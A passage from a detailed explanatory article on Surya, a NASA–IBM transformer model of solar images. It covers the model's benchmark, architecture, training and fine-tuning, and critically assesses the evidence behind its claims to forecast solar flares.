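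The developers left images from 2020 onward out of pretraining so that they and others could use them for testing. Flares from those years provide the cleanest test of Surya, provided nobody has used them to fine-tune the version being tested.

### SuryaBench

SuryaBench combines the prepared images with six smaller datasets, each for a different task. The images are the input, and the smaller datasets contain the answers a model should produce.

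| Task | What the model must produce | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Flare forecasting | Whether a strong flare will occur in the next 24 hours | 128,352 hourly labels |
| Active region segmentation | An outline of active regions that contain a polarity inversion line | 119,454 hourly masks |
| Active region emergence | Changes in surface brightness as a new region appears | 50 regions |
| Coronal field extrapolation | The magnetic field above the surface, in three dimensions | 51,156 sets of coefficients |
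| Solar wind forecasting | Wind speed near Earth four days later | 120,748 hourly measurements |
| Extreme ultraviolet spectra | The Sun's brightness at 1,343 wavelengths | 189,397 spectra |

The target solar wind speeds and ultraviolet spectra are direct instrument measurements, with the spectra coming from EVE. An automatic procedure made the masks by searching for places where strong fields of opposite direction lie close together, and a summary table in the same paper lists 109,175 masks. The coronal fields come from a computer simulation based on HMI data, so a model that does well on that task has learned to imitate the simulation, including any errors. The emergence task covers only 50 regions, so it offers much less variety than the others. The Surya paper reports scores for four of the six tasks, leaving out emergence and the coronal field.

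SuryaBench also suggests its own split of the images, separate from the one used to pretrain Surya, with 2010 to 2018 for training, 2019 for validation and 2020 for testing. In the same paper, Roy and colleagues recommend a two-week gap between sets, but the file counts show that the images cover practically all of 2019 and 2020, which leaves no room for one. They also recommend sampling the whole solar cycle, but both years lie close to its minimum, so a test on 2020 alone would include very few M+ flares.

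The paper lists other limits that no split of the data can fix. Earth's orbit is tilted relative to the Sun's equator, so SDO's images show slightly more of the Sun's north pole at one time of year and more of the south pole at another. The data preparation does not correct for this, so researchers who need exact solar latitudes have to do so themselves.

SDO cannot observe the Sun's far side, which matters more for flare forecasting. An active region can form and grow there for up to two weeks before it comes into SDO's view. The Sun turns about 13 degrees a day, so a region just beyond the eastern edge can rotate into view and produce a flare within the 24-hour forecast window, even though it does not appear in the image Surya receives.

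## How the model works and how it was trained

Surya is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens, represents each one as a list of numbers, and updates each list layer by layer using information from the others. Surya's tokens are small squares of the solar image, whereas a language model's are fragments of words. Surya takes in two sets of 13 images, the second taken an hour after the first, and produces a set of 13 images for an hour after that.

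The two input sets contain about 436 million numbers, or 1.7 gigabytes. Many of the design choices that Roy and colleagues describe in the Surya paper were ways to fit this much data into a GPU's memory.

### From images to tokens

Surya cuts each image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 256 rows of 256 patches, or 65,536 in all. For each patch, the model collects the pixel values from every channel at both times:

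2 times × 13 channels × 16 × 16 pixels = 6,656 values

A single linear layer turns these values into a token of 1,280 numbers:

z = Ep

Here p is the list of 6,656 pixel values, E is a matrix of learned weights with 1,280 rows and 6,656 columns, and z is the token. Each number in the token is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in the patch. The layer reduces 6,656 values to 1,280, a 5.2-fold compression. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, as do images taken an hour apart, so the layer can preserve much of the content. But later layers cannot recover any detail that this layer discards.

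A position embedding, a code made from waves of different lengths, marks where each patch lies in the image. About half of the patches lie beyond the Sun's edge, where the images show faint outer atmosphere or nothing. In their 2024 plan, Roy and colleagues said the empty background wastes computing capacity. They considered networks based on a spherical mesh instead, but noted that these are harder to build and that researchers know less about how they perform at large sizes.

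### Two spectral gating blocks

The tokens first pass through two spectral gating blocks. Each block treats the tokens as a grid of 256 by 256 and applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. Long waves describe broad features, such as a difference in brightness between two halves of the Sun, and short waves describe fine ones. The block strengthens or weakens each wave by a learned amount and then converts the result back into a grid:

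X′ = F⁻¹(W ⊙ F(X))

X is the grid of tokens, F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse. W contains the learned weights, and ⊙ means that the block multiplies each wave by its own weight. The weights are complex numbers, so they can shift a wave sideways as well as change its strength. The block finishes with

X_next = X + FFN(LN(X′))

LN, or layer normalisation, rescales the numbers in each token to a common average and spread. FFN, or feed-forward network, is a small network that processes each token separately. The block adds its result to the original X, so it only has to learn a change to the tokens.

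Every wave stretches across the whole image, so changing one affects all 65,536 tokens. This lets the model combine information from distant parts of the Sun with little computation. The filter's one major limitation is that its weights are the same for every image, so it cannot give extra weight to an active region that looks unstable.

The filters are also large. Describing a grid of real numbers takes only 256 by 129 waves, because the rest are mirror images. With 1,280 numbers per token and two real numbers in each complex weight, each filter has 84,541,440 parameters. Together, the two filters account for 169 million of Surya's 366 million parameters.

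### Eight attention blocks

Attention, the main mechanism of a transformer, does depend on the content of the image. For each token, the model calculates three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, and the tokens that match best contribute most to the update:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.

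With 65,536 tokens, there are about 4.3 billion pairs to score, and the calculation repeats several times in each block. Surya avoids this with long-short attention, which splits the work into two branches. The short branch compares tokens only within small square windows:

Short = softmax(Q_Ω K_Ωᵀ / √d + Δ) V_Ω

The symbol Ω marks the tokens in one window, and Δ is an optional adjustment for their relative positions. The long branch covers the whole image but first condenses it:

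K̄ = PK and V̄ = PV

Long = softmax(QK̄ᵀ / √d) V̄

The model calculates P, a set of mixing weights, from the keys, so P changes with the image. These weights reduce the 65,536 keys and values to a few weighted averages, and each token then compares its query with the averaged keys. The block adjusts the two branches to a similar scale, joins them and applies another feed-forward network.

The paper doesn't give the window size or the number of averages, but SpaceML's *Getting Started*, the guide for the Surya workshop, lists them as 2 and 4. A window of two by two tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels, which at the middle of the Sun's disk is an area about 14,000 kilometres across, slightly wider than Earth. Each comparison therefore involves four nearby tokens and four averages instead of 65,536 tokens, which reduces the work about 8,000-fold.

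Large active regions are many times wider than one of these windows. Roy and colleagues describe the windows as non-overlapping, so information can pass between neighbouring windows only through the four averages or the earlier spectral blocks. Whether this is enough to capture the structure of a complex region has to be judged from the tests.

### The decoder and the parameter count

After the last attention block, the decoder, a lightweight layer, separately converts each token of 1,280 numbers into 3,328 pixel values, which make up a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in 13 channels. Together, the patches form the 13 predicted images.

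The table shows roughly how the parameters divide among these parts. The figures follow from the layer sizes and from the total parameter count for a version of the model with ten attention blocks.

| Part | Parameters (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 9 | 2% |
| Two spectral gating blocks | 195 | 53% |
| Eight attention blocks | 158 | 43% |
| Decoder | 4 | 1% |

### Earlier designs

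The team arrived at this structure after two other attempts, which Roy and colleagues described in 2024. The first was a model with 1.8 billion parameters, about five times as many as Surya. They trained it to fill in hidden parts of each image and to predict an image 12 to 60 minutes later. They hid half of each image, and also tried hiding between 10% and 80%. After 30 passes through four years of data, they judged the results "not good at all".

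The developers' second model replaced attention with Fourier transforms. It learned faster, but its patches were 64 by 64 pixels, and the developers wanted smaller ones. It also ruled out hiding parts of the image, because a Fourier transform needs the whole image. They then combined the Fourier layers with long-short attention, which made patches of 16 by 16 pixels computationally feasible.

### The training task

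The developers pretrained Surya on forecasting. They gave the model two sets of images taken an hour apart, compared its prediction with what SDO recorded an hour later, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the difference. The later images took the place of labels. IBM Research contrasts this with Prithvi, its earlier model of Earth, which learned by filling in blacked-out parts of satellite images. Roy and colleagues chose forecasting partly because many of Surya's intended tasks were also forecasts.

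The measure of the difference is the mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = (1/N) ‖X_{t+1} − f(X_t, X_{t−1})‖²

X_t is the set of images at time t, in hours, and f is the model. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences over all pixels and channels, and N is the number of values. All values are on the common scale from the data preparation.

Squaring penalizes large errors heavily, which matters a great deal for flares. Suppose a small bright feature has a value of 10 against a background of 0, and the model cannot tell which of two places it will appear in. If the model picks the wrong place, the squared error is 100 for the missing feature plus 100 for the false one. Averaged over right and wrong guesses, the error is 100. If it predicts 5 in both places, the error is always 50. A blur therefore gives a lower average error, even though the real Sun would never look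 like that.

The same arithmetic applies when the input doesn't show whether a feature will appear at all. If a patch has a 10% chance of brightening from 0 to 10, predicting 10 gives an average squared error of 90, and predicting 0 gives 10. Predicting 1 gives the lowest average, 9. This type of training therefore favours a bright flare in the predicted image only when the input makes one very likely, for example because it has already started. A region with a modest chance of flaring should appear at most slightly brighter than usual.

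The developers tried to avoid this by training a version that produced a range of possible images. They added random noise inside the attention blocks and scored the range with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards forecasts with a realistic spread around the outcome. The images were more detailed, especially the magnetic maps, but occasionally had token-sized flaws. The released model produces a single prediction.

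The archive has images every 12 minutes, but each training example uses images from only three times, an hour apart. A short flare that starts and fades between two of those times leaves little direct trace in either the images the model receives or the ones it learns to predict.

In this first phase, the developers trained Surya for 160,000 steps on 128 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Each GPU processed one example per step, for a total of about 20.5 million examples. The training period contains at most about 346,000 time steps, so each was used as a starting time around 59 times on average. With that much repetition, a model can memorise particular events, so Surya's predictions for flares from the training period are weak evidence of forecasting ability.

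The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, fell gradually from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Three standard techniques reduced the memory needed:

- The GPUs divided the model's parameters among themselves instead of each holding a full copy.
- Most of the calculations used 16-bit numbers, although the Fourier transforms kept 32 bits.
- The GPUs discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

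### Rollout tuning

A model that predicts one hour ahead can go further if its output becomes part of its next input:

X̂_{t+1} = f(X_t, X_{t−1})

X̂_{t+2} = f(X̂_{t+1}, X_t)

X̂_{t+3} = f(X̂_{t+2}, X̂_{t+1})

The hats mark predicted images. From the third hour onward, all of the model's inputs are its own predictions, so errors can build up. The first phase of training does not prepare it for this, because every input in that phase is a real observation.

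The second phase, rollout tuning, deals with the problem by training the model on whole chains of predictions. The loss for a chain of K hours is the average of the errors at every step:

Rollout loss = (1/KN) [‖X_{t+1} − X̂_{t+1}‖² + … + ‖X_{t+K} − X̂_{t+K}‖²]

In the second phase of training, an error in the first hour adds to the penalty again if it makes later predictions worse, so the model learns to make predictions that it can use as inputs. Surya's developers lengthened the chain of predictions one hour at a time, up to five hours. This two-phase method was already common among developers of AI weather models.

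| Stage | Hours ahead | Training steps | Learning rate | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 1 | 160,000 | 0.0001 falling to 0.00001 | 128 |
| Rollout tuning | 2 | 20,000 | 0.00001 | About 64 |
| Rollout tuning | 3 | 4,000 | 0.000001 | About 64 |
| Rollout tuning | 4 | 4,000 | 0.000001 | About 64 |
| Rollout tuning | 5 | 4,000 | 0.000001 | About 64 |

The two-hour stage had the most training steps, partly because longer chains take more time per step and partly because its loss was still falling at the end. Rollout tuning reduced the error of 12-hour forecasts by 17.8%, although the model never trained on chains that long.

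Roy and colleagues write that the same code could handle chains of 24 hours on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They stopped at five hours because the GPUs were spending time waiting for images to load, so more processors alone would not have helped much.

### Which parts of the design mattered

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of a model and retrain the model to find out what that part contributes. Roy and colleagues trained Surya and three altered versions for 10,000 steps each on 16 GPUs, then compared the models' errors in predicting images one hour ahead.

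| Version | Parameters (millions) | GPU memory (mebibytes) | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 366 | 56,247 | 0.2198 |
| No spectral gating | 210 | 59,823 | 0.2196 |
| One input time | 362 | 55,411 | 0.2286 |
| Perceiver | 352 | 52,721 | 0.2346 |

The version without spectral gating had two more attention blocks in place of the gating blocks. It had 156 million fewer parameters, yet its error was very slightly lower. The gating blocks reduced memory use by 6% despite their extra weights, because much of the memory in training goes to intermediate results for the 65,536 tokens, and attention produces more of these. IBM Research suggested that the gating may also have filtered noise from the data, but it did not improve the one-hour error in this test.

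Surya's 366 million parameters are therefore a poor guide to its abilities, since the additional weights saved memory without adding accuracy.

A second input time lowered the error by only 3.8%, even though it takes two images to show how features are moving. Roy and colleagues suggest that compression partly explains the small improvement. With one input time, each patch has 3,328 values instead of 6,656, so the first layer compresses them only 2.6-fold and can keep more detail from the latest image.

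The developers tried to improve that first layer with the perceiver, which combines the channels using attention instead of Surya's simple weighted sum. The earlier solar model Solaris also uses a perceiver. In Surya, it raised the error by almost 7%, but it also took up so much memory that the developers had to enlarge the patches to 32 by 32 pixels, each with four times as many values to compress. The larger patches could account for some or all of the increase in error.

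These runs were all short. At one example per GPU per step, each version trained on about 160,000 examples, less than 1% of the number in Surya's full first phase. The results show which designs learn quickly at the start, but versions that perform equally well after 10,000 steps could differ after a longer run.

The developers also tested whether Surya would predict better if the Sun's rotation, which is faster at the equator than near the poles, was handled separately. They trained a tiny network of 642 parameters to shift each image along with the rotation, and then trained a transformer to predict only what the shift had missed. This worked less well than training the transformer to predict the whole image. Johannes Schmude of IBM found it "remarkable" that the model did better when it learned the rotation on its own.

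### Turning the image predictor into a flare classifier

The pretrained model produces images, while a flare forecast is a yes or no for the next 24 hours. To produce this forecast, developers replace the decoder with a new output layer and train the model again on labelled examples. The resulting classifier predicts the answer directly from data at the two input times, without first generating 24 hourly images and searching them for a flare. The classifier's skill and the quality of the predicted images therefore need separate tests.

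According to *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, the page where the group at Georgia State University shares its trained classifiers, the models take current images and images from an hour earlier as input. They are trained to predict whether the strongest flare in the next 24 hours will meet a given threshold, with separate versions for thresholds such as class C, M or X. Training and testing them requires about 70 terabytes of hourly images.

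Retraining all 366 million parameters on a limited number of flares would be expensive and could wipe out much of what the model had learned. Roy and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is a frozen weight matrix from the pretrained model. A has r rows and B has r columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀ but far fewer independent numbers. The rank r sets the size of the correction, and α sets its strength. A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 weights, while A and B with a rank of 8 have only 20,480 in total, or 1.25% as many. The developers also penalized large values in A and B, which discourages the model from moving far from its pretrained state.

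The workshop template from SpaceML applies LoRA to all attention and feed-forward layers, with r and α both set to 8. When the developers tested Surya on outlining active regions, they trained 4.1 million parameters, about 1% of the model. LoRA reduces the computation needed for training, but every forecast still has to run through the full network. Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned Surya to compare it with their own flare model, which has about 11.5 million parameters, and reported that Surya needed significantly more computing resources. They had already reduced the computation by leaving out many of the quiet examples, which also balanced the training data.

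### Reducing 65,536 tokens to one answer

The output layer has to summarise the whole Sun in one number. This is awkward for Surya, because its pretraining encourages each token to describe its own patch. The original decoder uses a token only to draw the pixels at that spot, so no token has to carry a summary of the entire disk. Roy and colleagues tried five ways of making one:

| Output design | How it combines the tokens |
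|---|---|
| Average pooling | Takes the average of each of the 1,280 numbers over all tokens |
| Max pooling | Takes the largest value of each number over all tokens |
| Attention pooling | Uses a new attention layer to weight the tokens, then adds them up |
| Transformer pooling | Adds a new attention block with a special token that collects information |
| Global class token | Inserts a special token after the spectral gating blocks, so that it passes through the existing attention blocks |

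Average and max pooling add few new parameters. With the pretrained weights frozen, they quickly gave reasonable flare forecasts and then stopped improving. Roy and colleagues explain that max pooling on a frozen model mostly picks out the brightest spots in the image the model is about to predict. A bright, active Sun is more likely to flare, so a classifier built this way can have some skill without recognising any pattern that leads up to a flare.

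Attention and transformer pooling can recognise patterns, but both overfitted heavily on flares, fitting the training examples closely and doing poorly on new ones. Their new layers are not pretrained, so they have to learn everything from the flare labels. An extra attention block as wide as Surya's own would have about 20 million parameters. SuryaBench covers far fewer separate flares than it has hourly labels, since a single flare can make 24 labels positive. A layer that large can memorise the regions that flared in the training years.

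The global class token avoids most of this because it adds only one token and reuses the existing attention blocks. Any of the five designs can be combined with LoRA, which produced the developers' strongest results. LoRA also eases the problem with pooling by letting the attention blocks change what they store in each token. The paper does not specify which output design produced the published flare scores. In the workshop code, users choose the type of pooling in a configuration file, according to SpaceML's *Finetuning Architecture and Finetuning*.

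Even within LoRA, adding trainable parameters does not always help. In *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis*, Marena, Muñoz Jaramillo and colleagues (2026) adapted Surya to turn ground-based images of the Sun in helium light into the ultraviolet images that SDO would have taken. They tried several ranks with about 680 training examples. For the 94 Å channel, raising the rank from 64 to 128 increased the average error on the validation images from 0.0628 to 0.0723, and for 193 Å, rank 32 was better than rank 64. For 304 Å, a more complex output layer barely changed the error, from 0.0724 to 0.0720. Each figure comes from a single run, and Marena and colleagues caution that the drop in accuracy at rank 128 does not by itself prove overfitting.

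They also acknowledge that they did not train the same network from random starting weights for comparison. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of an adapted model's accuracy comes from Surya's pretraining and how much from the network's design and the new training data. Roy and colleagues did not report such a comparison for their flare classifier either.

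## Tests of predicted images, and the flares examined one by one

Before fine-tuning, Surya can only predict later solar images from two earlier sets, the task it was pretrained on. Roy and colleagues compared the average error of these predictions with that of simple baselines, then examined the predicted images for three solar flares. The claim that Surya can predict flares two hours ahead is based on those three flares.

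### Errors from one to 12 hours ahead

One baseline was persistence, which repeats the latest image unchanged. It does badly because the Sun rotates. Near the middle of the disk a feature moves about 16 pixels in an hour, so a bright loop a few pixels wide no longer overlaps its earlier position, and persistence is wrong both where the loop was and where it is now.

The other baseline was the 642-parameter network that the developers trained to imitate solar rotation. It takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns the direction and distance to shift the image at that point. Because its input doesn't include the image itself, it makes the same shifts every time, and it cannot predict that anything will brighten, fade or appear.

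The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) on validation images, averaged over all 13 channels, in the scaled units Surya uses.

| Hours ahead | Persistence | Rotation model | Surya before rollout tuning | Surya as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.342 | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.401 | 0.227 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 0.455 | 0.249 | 0.239 |
| 6 | 0.944 | 0.597 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
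| 12 | 1.168 | 0.800 | 0.385 | 0.317 |

Because the scaling gives each channel a variance of about 1, filling every image with its channel's average value would give an error of roughly 1. Persistence does worse than that from about the eighth hour. Surya's error is 41% lower than the rotation model's at one hour and 60% lower at 12 hours. Its 12-hour forecasts have a smaller error than the rotation model's one-hour forecasts.

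Rollout tuning lowered the 12-hour error by 17.8%. Training on two-hour chains alone lowered it by 10.9%, and each extra hour, up to five, lowered it further. Roy and colleagues saw no sign that the gains at long range were running out. The one-hour error rose slightly, from 0.2013 to 0.2017. At two hours, the range of the flare claim, rollout tuning lowered the error by only 1.7%.

These averages are a poor measure of how well Surya predicts flares. About half of each image is the space around the Sun, and most of the rest is quiet. Roy and colleagues point out that a flare can add a lot to the error of a single image. But a flare covers a small area for a short time, so a model could miss most flares and still have a low average error over many days. Separate errors for flaring hours, or for the two channels that show flares best, would be more informative, but the paper gives only the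 overall average.

### Blurred detail and cleaner faint images

Because Surya trained on squared error, it blurs details that it cannot predict. The same tendency removes noise. To see how the two are connected, write the observed value of a pixel as y = s + n. Here s is the part that a model could work out from its input, and n is the rest, which averages zero and has no connection with the input. For a forecast f, the average squared error is

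E[(y − f)²] = E[(s − f)²] + E[n²]

where E means the average over many cases. No forecast can reduce the last term, so the best a model can do is to predict s and leave n out.

This harms the picture when n includes real detail. At 171 Å, where SDO's images are sharp, that detail includes exactly where thin loops of plasma will be in an hour. Roy and colleagues show close-ups of 600 by 600 pixels in which Surya's forecast is softer than the observation. The predicted magnetic maps lose their finest structure.

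The 94 and 335 Å channels show hot plasma but collect few photons, so much of what they record is random noise from the camera. Surya's forecasts leave out this noise and look cleaner than the real images. Roy and colleagues suggest that this could make the two channels more useful for studying small features. Scientists would have to check such images carefully, though, because the smoothing that removes noise can also remove faint features that are real but unpredictable. The images are also forecasts, so they cannot replace observations.

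Smoothing also complicates the comparison with the baselines. When persistence copies an image, it copies the noise too, and the next real image has different noise. If nothing on the Sun changed, persistence would have an error of 2E[n²], while a noise-free forecast would have an error of E[n²]. A model could therefore have half the error of persistence without predicting any change on the Sun. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the two input images would have made persistence a stronger baseline, but they used the simple version because they only wanted a point of reference.

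The rotation model blends neighbouring pixels as it shifts the image, which removes only some of the noise. Part of Surya's 41% lead at one hour therefore probably comes from smoothing. But at 12 hours Surya's error is only 40% of the rotation model's, and smoothing alone would not normally bring it below half. Surya has probably learned something about how solar features change beyond their rotation. A baseline that both rotated and smoothed the image would have shown how much it had learned.

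The probabilistic version the developers tried gave sharper images but occasional flaws the size of one token. At the middle of the disk a token is about 7,000 kilometres across, so a flaw in a hot channel might look like a small flare. In principle this kind of model would suit flares better, because someone could run it 100 times from the same input and use the share of images with a flare as a probability, which a single image cannot provide.

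### Three flares

To test whether Surya could predict images of a flare, Roy and colleagues started it "just prior to a solar flare event" and compared its images with those SDO recorded. They displayed the results at 94 or 131 Å. The table gives times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and its second row shows the time of the last real image Surya received.

| | 15 March 2015 | 7 January 2014 | 13 January 2015 |
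|---|---|---|---|
| Flare class | C9 | X1.2 | M |
| Last input | 00:12 | Between 15:24 and 17:24, depending on the run | 04:12 in the main example |
| Predicted images | 01:12 and 02:12 | Several, including 18:24 | 05:12 and 06:12 |
| Flare | Peak at 02:13 | Start at 18:04, peak at 18:32 | Sharp rise in emission around 04:24 |
| Place in the data | Training | Buffer, 7 days after the 2013 training data | Buffer, 13 days after the 2014 training data |

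**15 March 2015.** Roy and colleagues call this the St. Patrick's Day event, after the geomagnetic storm that reached Earth two days later, on 17 March. Surya received images from 23:12 on 14 March and 00:12 on 15 March. An area of the Sun brightens between its predictions for 01:12 and 02:12, as it did in reality. NASA presented this as a coronal mass ejection, but the brightening fits the flare, which peaked in X-rays at 02:13 according to NOAA's *St. Patrick's Day 2015 Geomagnetic Storm*.

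The images of this flare were in Surya's training data, and Roy and colleagues themselves say that one would expect a model trained in this way to at least remember such a bright feature. The forecast of the peak from two hours before is therefore a useful check that Surya can draw a flare in the right place, but it is not evidence that Surya can forecast a new one. The flare was also just short of class M, so it would have counted as no flare in a standard M+ forecast.

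**7 January 2014.** This flare was the largest of the three. NASA's *Sun unleashes first X-class flare of 2014* (2014) rated it X1.2 and placed it in a large sunspot group near the centre of the Sun's disk. Roy and colleagues show two runs with slightly different starting times. In the later run, the flare appears in the first predicted image, one hour ahead. Their caption implies that in the earlier run it appears only in the second image, two hours ahead.

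The picture in NASA's announcement shows an input from 15:24 beside a forecast for 18:24 that looks almost identical to the real image. Surya needs two inputs an hour apart, so 15:24 may be the earlier of the pair. If so, the later input was from 16:24, and the forecast was for two hours ahead, not the three NASA described.

The X-ray record indicates that the flare had not begun when the inputs were taken. Poollicht's *Sunspot region AR11944*, a page that lists the region's flares, gives this one's start as 18:04. An input from 15:24 is 2 hours and 40 minutes before that. Even the one-hour forecast for 18:24, which Roy and colleagues use in a close-up, must have had its last input at 17:24, 40 minutes before the start. Small brightenings in the region could have come earlier without affecting the official start time. NASA's caption mentions a "beginning phase", which suggests that the inputs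 already showed the flare. Because the flare proper started later, the case is better evidence for Surya on this point than the caption implies.

Forecasters were already expecting a large flare that day. The same region, 11944, had produced an M7.2 flare at 10:13. At 12:40, a bulletin reproduced in SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Tuesday, 7 January 2014* (2014) put the chance of M-class flares up to 9 January at 50% or more. In a notice to solar observers the next day, Bloomfield (2014) wrote that the X1.2 flare came after a "Major Flare Watch" had begun on the region.

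Surya might have added the timing. A forecaster in 2014 could say that region 11944 would probably flare within a day or two, but not that it would do so soon after 18:00. Judging whether Surya could requires its predictions for the rest of the day. If it had also predicted a bright flare over the region for 14:00 or 16:00, when no X-class flare occurred, the correct prediction for 18:24 would mean much less. Roy and colleagues show images from several starting times on 7 January, but they do not report whether any run predicted a flare that did not occur.

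Roy and colleagues open their paper with the flare of **13 January 2015**. Surya received images from 03:12 and 04:12 and predicted those for 05:12 and 06:12. The Sun's emission rose sharply around 04:24, 12 minutes after the last input, so both predicted images show the Sun well after the flare had begun. Although the predictions extend two hours ahead, they would have given only about 12 minutes' warning. With one set of images every 12 minutes, it is also hard to rule out that the region had begun to brighten by 04:12.

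Roy and colleagues also tested Surya on the same flare by adding up the values of all the pixels in each channel and plotting the total over time, joining the results of several runs that each forecast two hours ahead. They report that Surya's total stays close to the observed one in every channel except 1600 Å, including near the rapid change at 04:24.

Surya's shortest forecast is one hour, so any prediction for 04:24 had to use images from 03:24 or earlier. If the predicted total rises at 04:24, Surya forecast this flare at least an hour ahead, which would be the paper's best evidence that it can forecast flares. But Roy and colleagues describe the match in words and do not measure it. The Sun's total brightness changes slowly, so a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, would also match most of the plot closely. The few points just after 04:24 matter most, and the paper does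 not report the error there or compare it with persistence. A total over the whole disk also cannot show whether Surya put the brightening in the right region.

### Overlap with the training data

The two January flares lie in the buffer, although Roy and colleagues call them testing data in an appendix to the Surya paper. They say leakage "is not a concern" for either flare. The gap should be at least 13.5 days under the half-rotation rule.

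For the 2015 flare, 13 days is close enough to that rule, because almost every active region visible on 31 December 2014 had reached or passed behind the Sun's western edge by then.

The seven days before the 2014 flare fall well short of it, but Surya's training images from the last days of 2013 cannot have included the region that flared. Poollicht's list begins on 2 January 2014, with region 11944 near the eastern edge, 75 degrees from the centre. The Sun turns about 13 degrees a day, so the region was still out of sight on the far side on 31 December. It may have crossed the disk in early December, a full rotation before the flare, but it would have looked quite different then. Training images resume on 15 February, more than a rotation after either flare.

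Other regions on the disk on 7 January had been visible a week earlier, so the image as a whole is not independent of the training data. But the developers' reply is reasonable for the flare itself. The way they chose their cases is a more serious problem.

### What "two hours ahead" means

The announcements presented these examples as a general ability. A press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP said that Surya could provide an image of "where the flare is predicted to occur up to two hours out". Space.com's *Meet Surya, the 1st-of-its-kind AI model NASA and IBM built* said that the model had let researchers predict a flare's location for the first time. IBM Research wrote that Surya is thought to be the first model to give "a warning of this kind".

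The two-hour figure is the time between Surya's last input and its last predicted image. The warning time, from the last input to the start of the flare, ranged from about 12 minutes in the main 2015 example to well over an hour in the earlier 2014 run. The error test shows that Surya can also produce images for 12 hours ahead, but that does not mean it can forecast flares that early.

Location is the easier part of the prediction. Most large flares start in active regions, which are easy to see on the Sun's disk, and often one region is much more likely than the others to produce one. On 7 January 2014, a forecaster who picked the biggest sunspot group would have been right. The choice is not always obvious, since an earlier M1.0 flare that day came from a different region, but a test of location should at least compare Surya with the simple rule of picking the biggest group.

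The choice of cases weakens the claim most. Roy and colleagues chose times when they knew a flare had occurred and started the model shortly before. Every bright prediction in such a sample is a hit, so the sample cannot reveal false alarms. They also do not say how many flares they tried, so readers cannot tell whether the two from January are typical or the best of many. *FLARE-SSM* (2025), a paper on a model that forecasts flares up to 72 hours ahead, illustrates its results with two successes and a failure. In the failure, on 1 November 2020, the model predicted an X-class flare and the Sun produced only a C-class one. Its developers suspected that several regions near the edge of the disk caused the error. One failure does not measure a false-alarm rate, but it gives readers an idea of what tends to go wrong.

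Even if Roy and colleagues had picked the two January flares at random, the sample would be too small. A model that catches only 22% of all flares would still catch both of them about 5% of the time (0.22²), so two hits would not rule out a 22% catch rate.

The rate of false alarms is even harder to estimate from a few successful forecasts. According to NOAA averages, about 2,000 M1 flares alone occur in an 11-year cycle. The cycle contains roughly 48,000 two-hour periods, so at most about one in 24 would contain the start of such a flare. Suppose a model catches half of the flares and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet periods. In 1,000 periods with 40 flares, it would give 20 correct alarms and 48 false ones, so 71% of its alarms would be wrong, even if its predicted images of the 20 flares it caught were convincing.

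### What a systematic test would need

A proper test would start Surya at regular times, for example every hour, whether or not a flare followed. The images from 2020 onward are the natural choice, since the developers kept them out of pretraining, and the active years after 2021 contain far more large flares than the quiet ones before. Testers would have to settle several things in advance:

- **When the clock starts.** They would measure warning time from the last input to the start of the flare, and report separately any case in which the flare had already begun.
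- **How close a hit must be.** A flare predicted for 14:00 that arrives at 15:30 could count as a hit, or as a miss plus a false alarm. The score depends heavily on this choice.
- **Whether the place counts.** A model that predicts a flare in one region when another erupts has got the time right by luck.
- **What counts as a predicted flare.** Surya produces a picture, and someone has to decide how bright a patch must be before it means "yes".

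The last of these is the hardest because a flare's official class depends on its X-ray output, which SDO's cameras do not measure, and because Surya's blurring lowers the peaks in its images. Testers could choose a brightness threshold for the 94 or 131 Å channel using one set of years and apply it to another.

They could also convert the predicted images into X-ray values. *Improving Solar Flare Soft X-ray Classification With FOXES* (2026) describes a model that estimates the X-ray flux measured by NOAA's satellites from AIA images taken at the same time. FOXES doesn't forecast, but it could estimate the flux from an image Surya has predicted. Its weaknesses would carry over to the result. It gives values that are too low for the strongest X-class flares, probably because AIA barely detects plasma hotter than about 30 million kelvin. It also underestimated a flare at the edge of the Sun,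 where its input images cut off most of the atmosphere beyond the disk. Its developers built it for real images, so someone would first have to check how it handles Surya's smoother ones.

Testers could use yes-or-no forecasts to count hits, misses, false alarms and correct quiet periods, and then calculate the usual scores. Image persistence, which reuses the latest image as the forecast, would be too weak a baseline because a copied image can't contain a new flare. A rule based on recent activity would be better, such as predicting another flare from any region that has produced an M-class flare in the past day. That rule would have kept region 11944 on alert for the whole afternoon of 7 January 2014. To beat it, Surya would have to narrow down the hour of a flare without missing many more flares than the rule does.

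## The developers' test of 24-hour flare forecasts

The developers' test of 24-hour forecasts includes quiet hours, so it can reveal false alarms, unlike their examination of three individual flares. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned Surya as a yes-or-no classifier and compared it with two older neural networks. This comparison is the basis for the project's claim that Surya forecasts flares better than other models.

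### How each hour gets its label

The labels come from SuryaBench. For every hour from May 2010 to December 2024, Roy and colleagues looked up the flares that NOAA's satellites recorded in the following 24 hours. A flare counts only if it starts within that window. They ignored flares below class C because the records of weak flares are incomplete.

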